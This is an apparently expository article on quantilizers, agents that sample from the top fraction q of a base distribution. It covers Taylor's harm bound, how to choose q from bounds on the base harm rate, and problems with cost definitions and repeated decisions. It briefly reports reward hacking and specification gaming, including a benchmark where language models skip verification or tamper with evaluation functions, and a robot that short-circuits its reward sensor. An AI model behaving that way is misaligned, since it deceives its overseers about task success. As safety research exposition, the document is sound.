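# Bounding the base distribution's harm rate to choose a quantilizer's quantile size

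## What is a quantilizer, and why does its safety depend on its base distribution?

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that chooses its actions partly at random. It starts from a probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution, such as the things a competent person might do in the same position. It then draws at random from the few percent of that distribution that score best on its objective, whereas an ordinary optimizer looks for the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and her paper, *Quantilizers*, appeared in the papers of a 2016 AAAI workshop on AI, ethics, and society. Most of the interest in the design comes from a short theorem showing that, however much the objective leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the harm the base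 distribution already does. The designer picks the multiple.

### Objectives that leave something out

Almost any objective people can write down omits something they care about. The abstract of Taylor's paper, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduced in November 2015, describes an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* why leaving something out of an agent's objective can do far more harm than the omitted thing's value would suggest. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them all. While any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can raise its score by giving up a little of that attribute for a little more of an included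 one. So if the agent settles on a state at all, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but put only the first two into the objective. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it began. The same thing happens whichever two attributes they choose.

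An objective that mentions everything people value can still be unsafe if it is wrong in one place. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. The agent's objective matches theirs on the first three settings but gives the collision 1.0, so a maximizer always picks the collision. In a continuous version of the model, they prove that for any test of average agreement, however strict, some catastrophic objective passes it, because one can add a spike at the worst possible state and make it as thin as the test requires. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show how often real training would produce such an objective, but they take it as a reason to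 look at designs that limit optimization, including quantilizers.

Milder cases are easy to find. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling forever to hit a single boost, and simulated walkers that maximized their velocity by evolving large legs and falling over. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with an evaluation-related function. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

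In all of these cases, the omission causes harm among the highest-scoring actions. For ordinary actions, a decent objective mostly agrees with what the designer wants. But a search for the highest score favors actions whose scores are too high because the objective ignores what is wrong with them.

### The definition

Suppose an agent's task is to cut an office's electricity bill. Its *base distribution*, γ, is the probability distribution it draws actions from, which here is how often a human office manager would take each action. The *proxy utility*, U, is the imperfect objective that ranks the actions, here dollars saved per month. The *cost*, c, is a non-negative measure of the harm from an action that is left out of U. The agent never sees c, and the designer doesn't need to know it. The *quantile size*, q, is the fraction of the base distribution, starting from the actions with the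 highest proxy utility, that the agent may draw from. A *q-quantilizer* samples from that fraction and keeps the actions' relative frequencies under γ.

With invented numbers, and costs in arbitrary units, ten actions might look like this:

| Action | γ | U ($ per month) | c | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off ventilation and fire alarms | 0.01 | 900 | 100 | 0.10 |
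| Move to a cheaper tariff | 0.04 | 700 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Replace the old lamps | 0.05 | 600 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Turn the heating down three degrees | 0.10 | 500 | 2 | 0 |
| Shut down computers overnight | 0.20 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Close off unused rooms | 0.10 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorten the heating hours | 0.10 | 250 | 1 | 0 |
| Put up reminder notices | 0.20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the air filters | 0.10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
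| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "top tenth" is a tenth of the probability, not necessarily of the actions. Here it covers three actions, whose probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 add up to 0.10. The 0.1-quantilizer makes each of them ten times as likely. It saves $670 a month on average, compared with the $277 the manager would save. The *base cost*, which is the expected cost of an action drawn from γ, is 1.3. The quantilizer's expected cost is 10, all of it from switching off the fire alarms, which one manager in a hundred would do.

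The cutoff can fall partway through an action's probability. With q = 0.02, the slice includes all of the first action's 0.01 but only 0.01 of the second action's 0.04, so the quantilizer picks each with probability one half. Carey writes the general rule in three cases. When actions are ranked from highest U to lowest, the threshold action is the one at which the running total of γ reaches q. Every action above it gets probability γ(a)/q, the threshold action gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero.

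To approximate this, an agent could draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution γ, score them with U, and pick one at random from the best 100. The agent needs to be able to sample from γ and compute U, but it doesn't need to know anything about c.

### Why harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q

Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The *density ratio* Q(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely the action is under the quantilizer than under the base distribution γ. The proof has two steps.

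The first is that no density ratio exceeds 1/q. For an action above the threshold the ratio is exactly 1/q, and for one below it the ratio is zero. That leaves the threshold action. The slice of γ that it contributes is q minus the total of everything above it, and this slice cannot be larger than the action's own base probability, since otherwise the running total would not yet have reached q. Dividing the slice by q gives the action's probability under the quantilizer, so here too

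Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

For the second step, take any cost function whose values are never negative, multiply both sides by c(a), and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. The argument assumes only that c is non-negative, so the inequality holds for every such cost function, including those nobody has thought of. If some actions had negative cost, meaning hidden benefits, multiplying by c(a) would reverse the inequality for those actions, and summing over all actions would no longer prove the bound.

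For q = 0.1 the limit is 10 times the base cost, and for q = 0.01 it is 100 times; these are the figures in MIRI's announcement. In the office the actual cost stays somewhat below the limit:

| q | Expected saving ($ per month) | Expected cost | Limit (1.3/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 454 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 585 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 670 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 50 | 65 |
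| 0.01 | 900 | 100 | 130 |

The two right-hand columns would match in every row if all the harmful actions were at the very top of the ranking. Most of the harm in this example is there, but a small remainder comes from the heating measures, which drop out of the slice as q shrinks.

At q = 1, the agent draws from the whole base distribution γ and imitates the manager. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that, as Carey notes, picks the best action among those to which γ gives some probability. At every q, the agent cannot take an action that the manager would never take. For values of q between 0 and 1, the agent is what MIRI described as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

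The limit applies to classes of actions as well as single ones, which matters for an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough". A satisficer accepts any action whose score meets some threshold. Building a powerful maximizer to do the work would meet almost any threshold, so a satisficer might well do that. A quantilizer delegates to a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution γ does. If γ is based on the behavior of people who rarely do this, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

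### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved a converse. If a policy P has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function, then every density ratio between P and the base distribution is at most 1/q.

To see this, suppose P breaks the rule at one action, a*, so that P(a*) is greater than γ(a*)/q. Choose a cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) at that action and zero everywhere else. The base cost is γ(a*) times 1/γ(a*), which is 1. The expected cost under P is P(a*)/γ(a*), which exceeds the limit of 1/q. In the office, a policy that moves to the cheaper tariff half the time makes that action 12.5 times as likely as it is under the manager. If changing tariff were the only harmful action on the list, with a cost of 25, the manager's expected cost would be 1 and the policy's would be 12.5, above the 10 that q = 0.1 allows. If γ(a*) is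 zero, a harm that attaches only to a* adds nothing to the base cost, so the expected cost under P can be arbitrarily large.

Any policy that keeps to the 1/q limit for every cost function can therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The q-quantilizer gives the action with the highest proxy utility its full cap, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy within these caps has higher expected proxy utility, because any policy that departs from this procedure assigns probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, and would gain by moving that probability to the better action.

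The same optimization appears in finance. Expected Shortfall at level α is, roughly, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the Basel III banking rules use it as their reference measure of market risk. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (Herdegen and Munari, 2023) shows that it equals the largest expected loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes so that none becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. For a finite list of outcomes, the reweighting that achieves this multiplies the probabilities of the worst ones by 1/α, gives the remaining probability to the outcome at the boundary, and sets the others to zero. A quantilizer reweights its base distribution by the same rule, with proxy utility in place of loss, then samples an action from the result and takes it.

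Other ways of mixing imitation with optimization lack this guarantee. A common one is to maximize a weighted sum of the proxy utility and a score for resembling the demonstrations. Carey points out that such an agent still chooses a single action. If there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, so the chosen action's density ratio is enormous and the possible harm has no useful limit.

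Taylor's optimality result depends heavily on the designer's ignorance of the cost function c. It compares policies under every conceivable cost function, and a designer who knows something about c can do better. If the office's owner were certain that changing the tariff is harmless, an agent that always changed it would save $700 at no cost, while the 0.1-quantilizer would save $670 at a cost of 10. Quantilization is for designers who don't know the costs of the available actions.

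### The size of the base cost

In the railway junction example, let the cost be 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The base cost is then the probability of a collision under the base distribution γ, called its *harm rate* p. A 0.1-quantilizer causes a collision in a single decision with probability at most 10p (a long run of decisions raises further problems). If γ comes from trained signallers who would leave the switches in the fatal position one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000, even if its objective ranks the collision first. Suppose instead that γ comes from people flicking the switches idly, one in ten of whom cause a crash. The limit is now 10 × 0.1 = 1, so it gives no protection, and a quantilizer whose objective ranks the collision first would crash the trains every time.

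The theorem is equally valid in both cases, and q is the same. MIRI warned in its announcement that the method "depends strongly" on how one specifies γ, and the junction example shows how strongly. A proof that harm grows at most tenfold is a reason to trust the agent only if someone can also bound the harm under the base distribution. That bound has to come from evidence about the base distribution, since c is not used to construct the quantilizer.

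## How does a bound on base cost determine the quantile size?

Nobody knows the exact base cost of a real base distribution, but a designer may have grounds to think it does not exceed some number κ, called a *base-cost bound*. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost, so it is at most κ/q. The designer can use κ/q to choose q in two ways. One is to decide how much harm is acceptable and find the smallest q that keeps κ/q within that amount. The other is to put harm and proxy utility on one scale and find the q with the best guaranteed total.

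### Spending a fixed risk budget

The *risk budget*, B, is the largest expected cost, or probability of harm, that the designer will accept from the quantilizer. Staying within it requires κ/q ≤ B, which rearranges to

q ≥ κ/B.

Expected proxy utility never falls as q shrinks, so a designer whose only constraint is the budget will choose the smallest permitted value, κ/B. Suppose the evidence bounds the base distribution's harm rate at one in a million per decision, and the designer accepts a rate of one in ten thousand from the quantilizer. Then q is 0.01, and the quantilizer draws from the top 1% of the base distribution.

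The ratio B/κ, here 100, measures how much selection the evidence supports. If it is 1, the agent can only imitate the base distribution. If it is below 1, no q qualifies, because even imitation might exceed the budget. To select ten times as hard with the same budget, at q = 0.001, a designer needs a bound ten times lower, which means evidence that the harm rate is at most one in ten million.

In the office example, the base cost was 1.3. If the owner can defend κ = 2 and accepts an expected cost of 10, q is 0.2. The agent then saves $585 a month at an expected cost of 6. Most of the gap between 6 and 10 arises because κ is higher than the actual base cost, and a little arises because a mildly harmful action falls below the cutoff. The owner can't see either margin, and so can't safely lower q to use it.

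This budget rule doesn't require harm and proxy utility to share a unit, but it doesn't account for the benefit of a smaller q. With κ = 2, raising the budget from 20 to 100 lowers the permitted q from 0.1 to 0.02. The agent then saves $130 more a month but does five times as much harm in expectation, and the owner can't use the rule to decide whether the extra savings justify the extra harm.

### Trading proxy utility against the worst case

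In January 2016, Taylor published a formulation that weighs the two against each other, in the post *Another view of quantilizers: avoiding Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for it. In this formulation, the proxy utility U is an estimate of the true utility, and the designer knows only that its average error over the base distribution γ is at most κ. An imaginary adversary then chooses the true utility to be as bad for the agent as this limit allows. Making an action better than its score would only help the agent, so the adversary sets the true utility to U − c, where the cost c is never negative and averages at most κ under γ.

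Suppose the agent follows some policy P whose largest density ratio is t. Its expected cost is then at most tκ, and the adversary can reach that limit by putting all the cost on the action with the largest ratio, as in the proof of Taylor's converse. So P guarantees its expected proxy utility minus tκ, and no more. Since no policy with density ratios up to t = 1/q has higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer, only q is left to choose, and the agent should pick the value that maximizes

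E_q[U] − κ/q,

where E_q[U] is the q-quantilizer's expected proxy utility. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, for a utility of zero, so it should act only if this maximum is positive.

Unlike the budget rule, this trade-off rule needs harm in the same units as U. The office's owner would have to put a price on it. At $10 per unit of harm, with κ = 2, the penalty is $20/q:

| q | Expected saving ($) | Penalty ($) | Guaranteed value ($) |
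|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 | 20 | 257 |
| 0.5 | 454 | 40 | 414 |
| 0.2 | 585 | 100 | 485 |
| 0.1 | 670 | 200 | 470 |
| 0.02 | 800 | 1,000 | −200 |

The best value of q is exactly 0.2. The guaranteed value is the total score in the slice minus the penalty, all divided by q. Like an average, it rises only if an added action scores above it. At q = 0.1 the guarantee is $470 and the next action, turning the heating down three degrees, scores $500, so the slice should widen. At q = 0.2 the guarantee is $485 and the next action scores $400, so the slice should not widen further.

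A smooth example gives a formula. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1 across the base distribution. The top fraction q then has scores from 1 − q to 1, averaging 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − κ/q.

The guaranteed value is largest at q = √(2κ). For κ = 0.005, this gives q = 0.1, with an average score of 0.95, a penalty of 0.05, and a guaranteed value of 0.9. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees only 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. Because the best q is proportional to the square root of κ, reducing it to 0.01 would require a bound a hundred times tighter, κ = 0.00005. If κ is 0.5, the best q is 1.

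All of this depends on κ being right. If the true base cost is 0.5, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a floor of 0.95 − 0.5/0.1 = −4.05, while imitation would have had a floor of 0. The quantilizer's advantage is already gone at a true base cost of 0.05, ten times the bound, where both floors are 0.45. Overestimating the base cost lowers the floor much less. A designer who assumes 0.05 when the truth is 0.005 picks q ≈ 0.32 and gets a floor of 0.83 instead of 0.9. So under this rule a designer who is unsure of κ should round it up.

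Carey restates the problem in terms of demonstrations. True performance is U plus an implicit reward that nobody wrote down, and the demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. When the implicit reward is never positive, k takes the place of κ and the guarantee is the same. Carey then allows hidden benefits of up to b per action, which lowers the guarantee by a further b(1 − q)/q. The guarantee falls because k now limits an average in which benefits among the low-ranked actions can cancel extra harm among the high-ranked ones, and the quantilizer discards those benefits but keeps the harm. In the uniform example with q = 0.1, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 cuts the guarantee from 0.9 to 0. The best choice becomes q ≈ 0.46, with a guarantee of about 0.64. Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation has a guaranteed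 minimum performance.

### Limiting the number of corrupt states

A count of the states where the objective is wrong can also determine the quantile size. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal may be faulty, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reading by short-circuiting its sensor in the shower. Their model has finitely many states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true reward in corrupt states.

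They begin by proving that some limit on corruption is necessary. If any true reward could lie behind any observed one, then for every world there is another with the same observations in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Every policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

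Their theorem on quantilization therefore assumes that at most m of the n states are corrupt. (They write q for this number, which here would clash with the quantile size.) It also assumes an easy environment:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For every x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the states have a true reward below x, so at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more.

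The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √(m/n), goes there, and stays. The theorem concerns its long-run regret, which is how far its average true reward falls short of what an agent that knew the true rewards could get. This regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

If the threshold is 1 − s, at least sn states pass it, and at most m of those are corrupt, so the agent lands on an uncorrupted state with probability at least 1 − m/(sn). An uncorrupted state that passes has a true reward of at least 1 − s, while a corrupt one might have a true reward of zero. The long-run reward is therefore at least (1 − s)(1 − m/(sn)). This bound is largest when s = √(m/n). If one state in a thousand is corrupt, s is about 0.03 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

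In quantilizer terms, the base distribution is uniform over states, the bound on the harm rate is κ = m/n, and the slice contains at least a fraction √κ of the states. The uniform example above gave √(2κ) instead because the trade-off rule uses the slice's average score, whereas Everitt and colleagues count each uncorrupted state as earning only the threshold score.

The result also depends on the quantilizer's base distribution. In another example, one action leads to a sound state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. Choosing uniformly between the two states leads to the corrupt state half the time, while choosing uniformly among many actions almost always does. A κ that holds for one of these distributions is therefore useless for the other.

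Everitt and colleagues concede that real problems rarely let an agent stay in any state it likes. They present a more general agent that chooses among policies that collect rewards in different states. Its bound can be much weaker, because an agent that has to move between states spends little time in any rewarding state. They offer this design for theoretical purposes only.

They also ran a test on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. The formula's threshold is 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. With four goal tiles, the quantilizer using this threshold averaged a true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.009 for an ordinary learner that got stuck on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile, it averaged only 0.05, while a quantilizer with a threshold of 0.2 averaged 0.38. That difference is odd because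 both thresholds admit the same two tiles, and choosing evenly between them would average 0.45. The agent they ran apparently didn't follow the definition of a quantilizer. The test is decent evidence that randomizing helps, but it can't show that the formula picks a good threshold.

### When the bound itself may be false

A count of corrupt states is an assumption. A bound estimated from data has some probability δ of being false, which is 0.05 for a 95% confidence bound. If the bound holds, the budget rule keeps the probability of harm to at most B. If it fails, nothing in the argument prevents harm from being certain. Over the whole procedure of collecting data, choosing q and acting once,

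P(harm) ≤ (1 − δ)·B + δ ≤ B + δ.

With a budget of one in ten thousand and a 95% bound, the total is about 0.05, which is 500 times the budget. A smaller κ at the same confidence level doesn't help, since δ alone is already far too large. If B is to cover both sources of risk, δ has to be smaller than B, and the budget rule becomes

q ≥ κ/(B − δ).

The designer might give half of the one-in-ten-thousand budget to δ, which means working at 99.995% confidence. If the evidence still supports κ = one in a million at that level, q doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. (The sample needed to support it is a separate problem.)

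Safety engineers met the same difficulty with software. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) show that if an expert believes a system fails on at most a fraction y of demands, and gives probability x to being wrong, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. To claim that this probability is at most one in a thousand, an expert who believes the failure rate is at most one in ten thousand has to be 99.91% confident in that belief. They call this result disappointing and too conservative for practical use until there is also a record of failure-free operation.

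Their worst case assigns all of the expert's doubt to a system that fails every time, which is implausible for most software. The corresponding case for a quantilizer is much more plausible, because the base distribution's harm rate only has to reach q, not 1. At q = 0.01, if one action in a hundred is harmful and those actions happen to score highest, the quantilizer does harm every time.

A designer could avoid a separate δ by stating a full probability distribution over the harm rate. Bishop and colleagues note that the probability of failure on the next demand is then the mean of that distribution. The designer can use this mean as κ, but unlikely high values tend to dominate it. Someone who is 99% sure that the harm rate is one in a million, but gives a 1% chance to its being one in a hundred, has a mean of just over one in ten thousand. With that κ, even imitating the base distribution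 (q = 1) slightly exceeds the example's budget.

Experience can shrink this problem quickly, because a run without failures counts most heavily against high failure rates. In one case from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand falls from 0.0105 to about 0.0006 after 50 demands without a failure. Further success cannot take it below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how far below that figure the rate might be. The calculation assumes that the test demands are representative and that no failure goes unnoticed.

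When harms differ in size, the designer also needs to know the largest possible cost, C. If the bound on base cost has probability δ of being false, that possibility adds at most δC to the expected cost. If there is no largest cost, the designer can guarantee a finite expected cost only if the bound is certain.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to choose the limit on the density ratio directly. It starts with an untried optimized policy and a safe policy whose expected loss is already within the user's tolerance. It caps the optimized policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The cap β limits the density ratio much as 1/q does in a quantilizer.

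To choose β, the method reweights each loss observed under the safe policy by how much more likely its action would become, then adds a term that treats the next, unseen action as if it had the largest possible loss. It starts from a cautious β and raises it as long as this adjusted average stays within the tolerance. The expected loss is then at most the tolerance plus a correction, which depends on how much the chosen β would change if one observation were different. The guarantee averages over possible datasets, so it doesn't need an added δ.

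This approach can permit much larger departures from the base distribution than κ/B would. The budget rule assumes that all the harm is in the actions the agent makes more likely, whereas Prinster and colleagues look at which actions the observed losses came from. Small tolerances still require many observations. With losses between 0 and 1 and an action that becomes 100 times as likely, the term for the next action is roughly 100/(n + 100) for n observations. Reducing it to one in ten thousand takes about a million observations, even if all of them are harmless.

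The experiments used far looser tolerances. One, on choosing training data, allowed a 20% chance of breaking a constraint. In another, on designing sequences that stand in for biological molecules, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's sequences were soon infeasible, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control. The guarantee also applies to exact weights, which take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. Someone must also observe and score every loss for the method to work. A harm that nobody recognizes counts as zero in the average, so the method will raise β as though the action had been safe.

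## What exactly has to be bounded?

A designer who defends a base-cost bound κ has to say what counts as a cost and how much behavior the bound covers. The answers can change κ by many orders of magnitude, and some leave the quantilizer with no guarantee. MIRI warned in 2015 that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad, and also in repeated games. The first problem comes from how cost is defined, and the second from counting decisions one at a time when the harm may come from a series of them.

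### Harm compared with doing nothing

Taylor suggested measuring an action's cost as the value lost by taking it instead of doing nothing:

c(a) = max{0, E[V(do nothing)] − E[V(a)]},

where V is the true utility. An action that does worse than nothing costs the difference. One that does better costs zero, however much better it is, because the theorem allows no negative costs.

The trade-off rule needs a different cost, because its κ bounds the average amount by which U overestimates the true value. In the office example, with harm priced at $10 a unit, turning the heating down three degrees saves $500 and does $20 of harm. The action is $480 better than doing nothing, so it costs zero on Taylor's measure but $20 as an overestimate. Switching off the ventilation and fire alarms saves $900 and does $1,000 of harm, so it costs $100 on Taylor's measure and $1,000 as an overestimate. Averaged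 over everything the manager might do, the base cost is $1 on Taylor's measure and $13 as an overestimate. An owner who put the $1 figure into the trade-off rule would set the penalty at a thirteenth of what it should be.

The do-nothing baseline also works only where inaction is tolerable. If an agent runs a reactor's cooling system, doing nothing may cause a meltdown, and any action with an even slightly better outcome would then have zero cost. The base cost could therefore be zero even for a dangerous base distribution. Here the designer needs another baseline, such as handing control to a human operator.

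### Remote effects of ordinary actions

Taylor herself raised a difficulty with counting only harms. Ordinary acts may have large, remote consequences through long chains of small events (butterfly effects). Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, give the example of driving to the movies. The drive alters the traffic, which alters when some couples conceive and therefore who is born, and this may eventually save some people from car accidents and put others into them. The gains and losses may well balance on average, but a cost function that counts the losses and scores the gains as zero will give an enormous base cost.

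Suppose that each action the office manager might take, specified to the minute, leads to a remote gain or loss of 1,000 units, and that half of the base distribution falls on each side. The average remote effect is zero, but the base cost is 500. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer's limit is 5,000, which is more than the largest possible loss from any action. The quantilizer could actually reach that largest loss, because half of the base distribution is harmful and the agent draws from only a tenth. Its entire slice may therefore consist of harmful actions, without the benefits that offset them in the base distribution.

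Whether it does so depends on the ranking. If U is unrelated to remote effects, the top tenth should contain about as many lucky actions as unlucky ones, and the quantilizer will average zero, like the manager. The danger is that high scores may be linked to remote harm. Taylor had in mind a superintelligence that could predict which ordinary actions would turn out well and which badly. If such an agent ranked actions by, say, money saved over fifty years, it might create that link without anyone intending it.

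The definition of cost also depends on the agent's knowledge. Remote effects drop out of c only for someone who can't tell a lucky minute from an unlucky one, because their expectation E[V(a)] averages the gains and losses before the subtraction. A κ calculated from human expectations may therefore be much too low for an agent that ranks actions using better predictions. Taylor left open how much of a problem this would be in practice.

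Moral philosophers have encountered the same asymmetry. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that if reasons against doing harm outweigh reasons to benefit people, the long-run effects of everyday acts imply that we should do as little as possible. Their argument relies on the premise, quoted in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), that we have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among an act's indirect effects. Howard Nye argues that butterfly effects undermine even moderate rules, which treat harming as harder to justify than failing to prevent harm, but sometimes justifiable. Taylor's cost function is an extreme case because it gives no credit for benefits. Doing nothing always has zero cost, and if remote harms count, a risk budget may exclude even imitation.

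MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is to accept a demanding duty of beneficence focused on the long term. That doesn't help a designer who turned to quantilization because nobody could write down the true utility. A more practical response is to limit which harms count, for instance to injuries in the building within a year. MIRI mentions Taylor's related idea of "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a specified domain. Such a limit can bring κ down to something people could estimate, but the guarantee then covers only the harms within the limit.

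### Why a bound on net harm is too weak

It is tempting to avoid the problem by letting good actions offset bad ones and bounding the average. Carey worked out what this gives up. If the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations, the best strategy depends on how far it can go for a single action:

| Implicit reward of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
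|---|---|---|
| Never positive | Quantilizer | E_q[U] − k/q |
| Never below −C, no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator | The larger of max U − C and E[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator | E[U] − k |

With no upper limit on hidden benefits, an adversary can give every action in the quantilizer's slice the full harm C and offset that harm in the average with large benefits on actions outside the slice. The quantilizer then guarantees only E_q[U] − C. A maximizer risks the same C but scores higher on U. In the smooth example, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and k = 0.005, if C is 0.3, the maximizer guarantees 0.7, the 0.1-quantilizer 0.65 and the imitator 0.495. If C is 10, the maximizer guarantees −9 and imitation is the best choice. No quantile size between 0 and 1 gives the best guarantee at any value of C.

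If harms have no limit either, two actions are enough to remove the guarantee. Suppose the demonstrator takes each action half the time, and one has a hidden harm of a million while the other has a hidden benefit of a million. Imitating the demonstrator gives an average of zero. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks the harmful action higher takes it every time and loses a million, and the same example works with any larger number. Carey's general proof uses the same construction. Any strategy other than exact imitation takes some action more often than the demonstrator did and another less often, so the adversary can assign a harm to the first and a compensating benefit to the second.

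A quantilizer can do well without a guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers in a pinball game where the unstated wish was that the player not trap the ball between two bumpers, so the implicit reward was never positive. The other task used a simulated hopping robot that got its explicit reward for leaning forward, and its implicit reward could be positive or negative. The quantilizers had a guarantee only in pinball, but they did somewhat worse than imitation there and did best with the hopping robot. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, which may partly explain these results.

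A designer who wants the guarantee needs κ to bound gross harm. Gains and losses can cancel within a single action, because c uses the action's expected value, but one action's gains can't offset another's losses.

### From one decision to many

A quantilizer that makes many decisions can apply the cutoff to each decision or to the whole series. Taylor showed the difference with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution γ is uniform, and q is 0.125.

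If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs make up 1/64 of the pairs γ would produce. If it quantilizes the pair, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those adding up to at least 1.5. Suppose that only pairs with both numbers above 0.875 do any harm. The separate quantilizer always produces such a pair, so its expected cost is 64 times the base cost. The joint quantilizer does so one time in eight, so its expected cost is 8 times the base cost, which is within the theorem's bound.

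The separate quantilizer also has a higher average, 1.875 against 1.667. But a joint quantilizer with q = 1/64, which has the same worst-case factor of 64, averages 1.882, so choosing the pair together is better for a given worst case.

The probability of a series of independent choices is the product of the separate probabilities. If each choice becomes up to 1/q times as likely, a series of T choices becomes up to

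(1/q)^T

times as likely. To keep the overall factor down to F, each step needs q = F^(−1/T). For a factor of 100 over 100 steps this is about 0.955, so the agent must keep 95.5% of the base distribution at every step and can discard only the worst 4.5%. Here is what that means for 100 of Taylor's games:

| Method | Average total score | Worst-case cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50 | 1 |
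| Each game separately, q = 0.955 | 52.3 | 100 |
| All 100 games together, q = 0.01 | about 57.7 | 100 |
| Each game separately, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 10^200 |

An agent can quantilize a whole series of actions without fixing every move in advance. A commenter on the post *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* points out that the agent can sample each action conditional on the earlier ones, following the distribution that the joint quantilizer implies. In the two-number game, it would draw the first number from between 0.5 and 1, favoring higher values, and then draw the second from whatever range keeps the total at 1.5 or more. The risk multiplies when the agent instead applies a new cutoff at every step.

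If the environment responds to the agent, the quantilizer has to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation that might arise. In Carey's experiments on multi-step tasks, each action was a whole policy and its reward was the total over an episode. The designer then needs a base distribution over policies and a bound on the harm those policies cause over a complete run.

### When costs add up

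The factor (1/q)^T is a worst case in which all the harm lies in particular combinations of choices. Suppose instead that the total cost is a sum, with one term for each decision, and that no decision changes the circumstances of another. Each term grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so their sum does too:

Σ E_Q[c_t(a_t)] ≤ (1/q) · Σ E_γ[c_t(a_t)].

Quantilizing each decision separately then gives the same guarantee as quantilizing a single choice, except that the sum on the right covers the entire run. With a base harm rate of one in a million per decision and q = 0.01, the expected number of harmful decisions is at most 0.0001 per decision and 0.01 over 100 decisions. The probability of at least one harmful decision can't exceed that expected number, so the sum bounds it too.

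Taylor warned against assuming additivity. In her example, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Unknown to anyone, another computer writes a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. This starts a dangerous AI if the trades spell out its source code.

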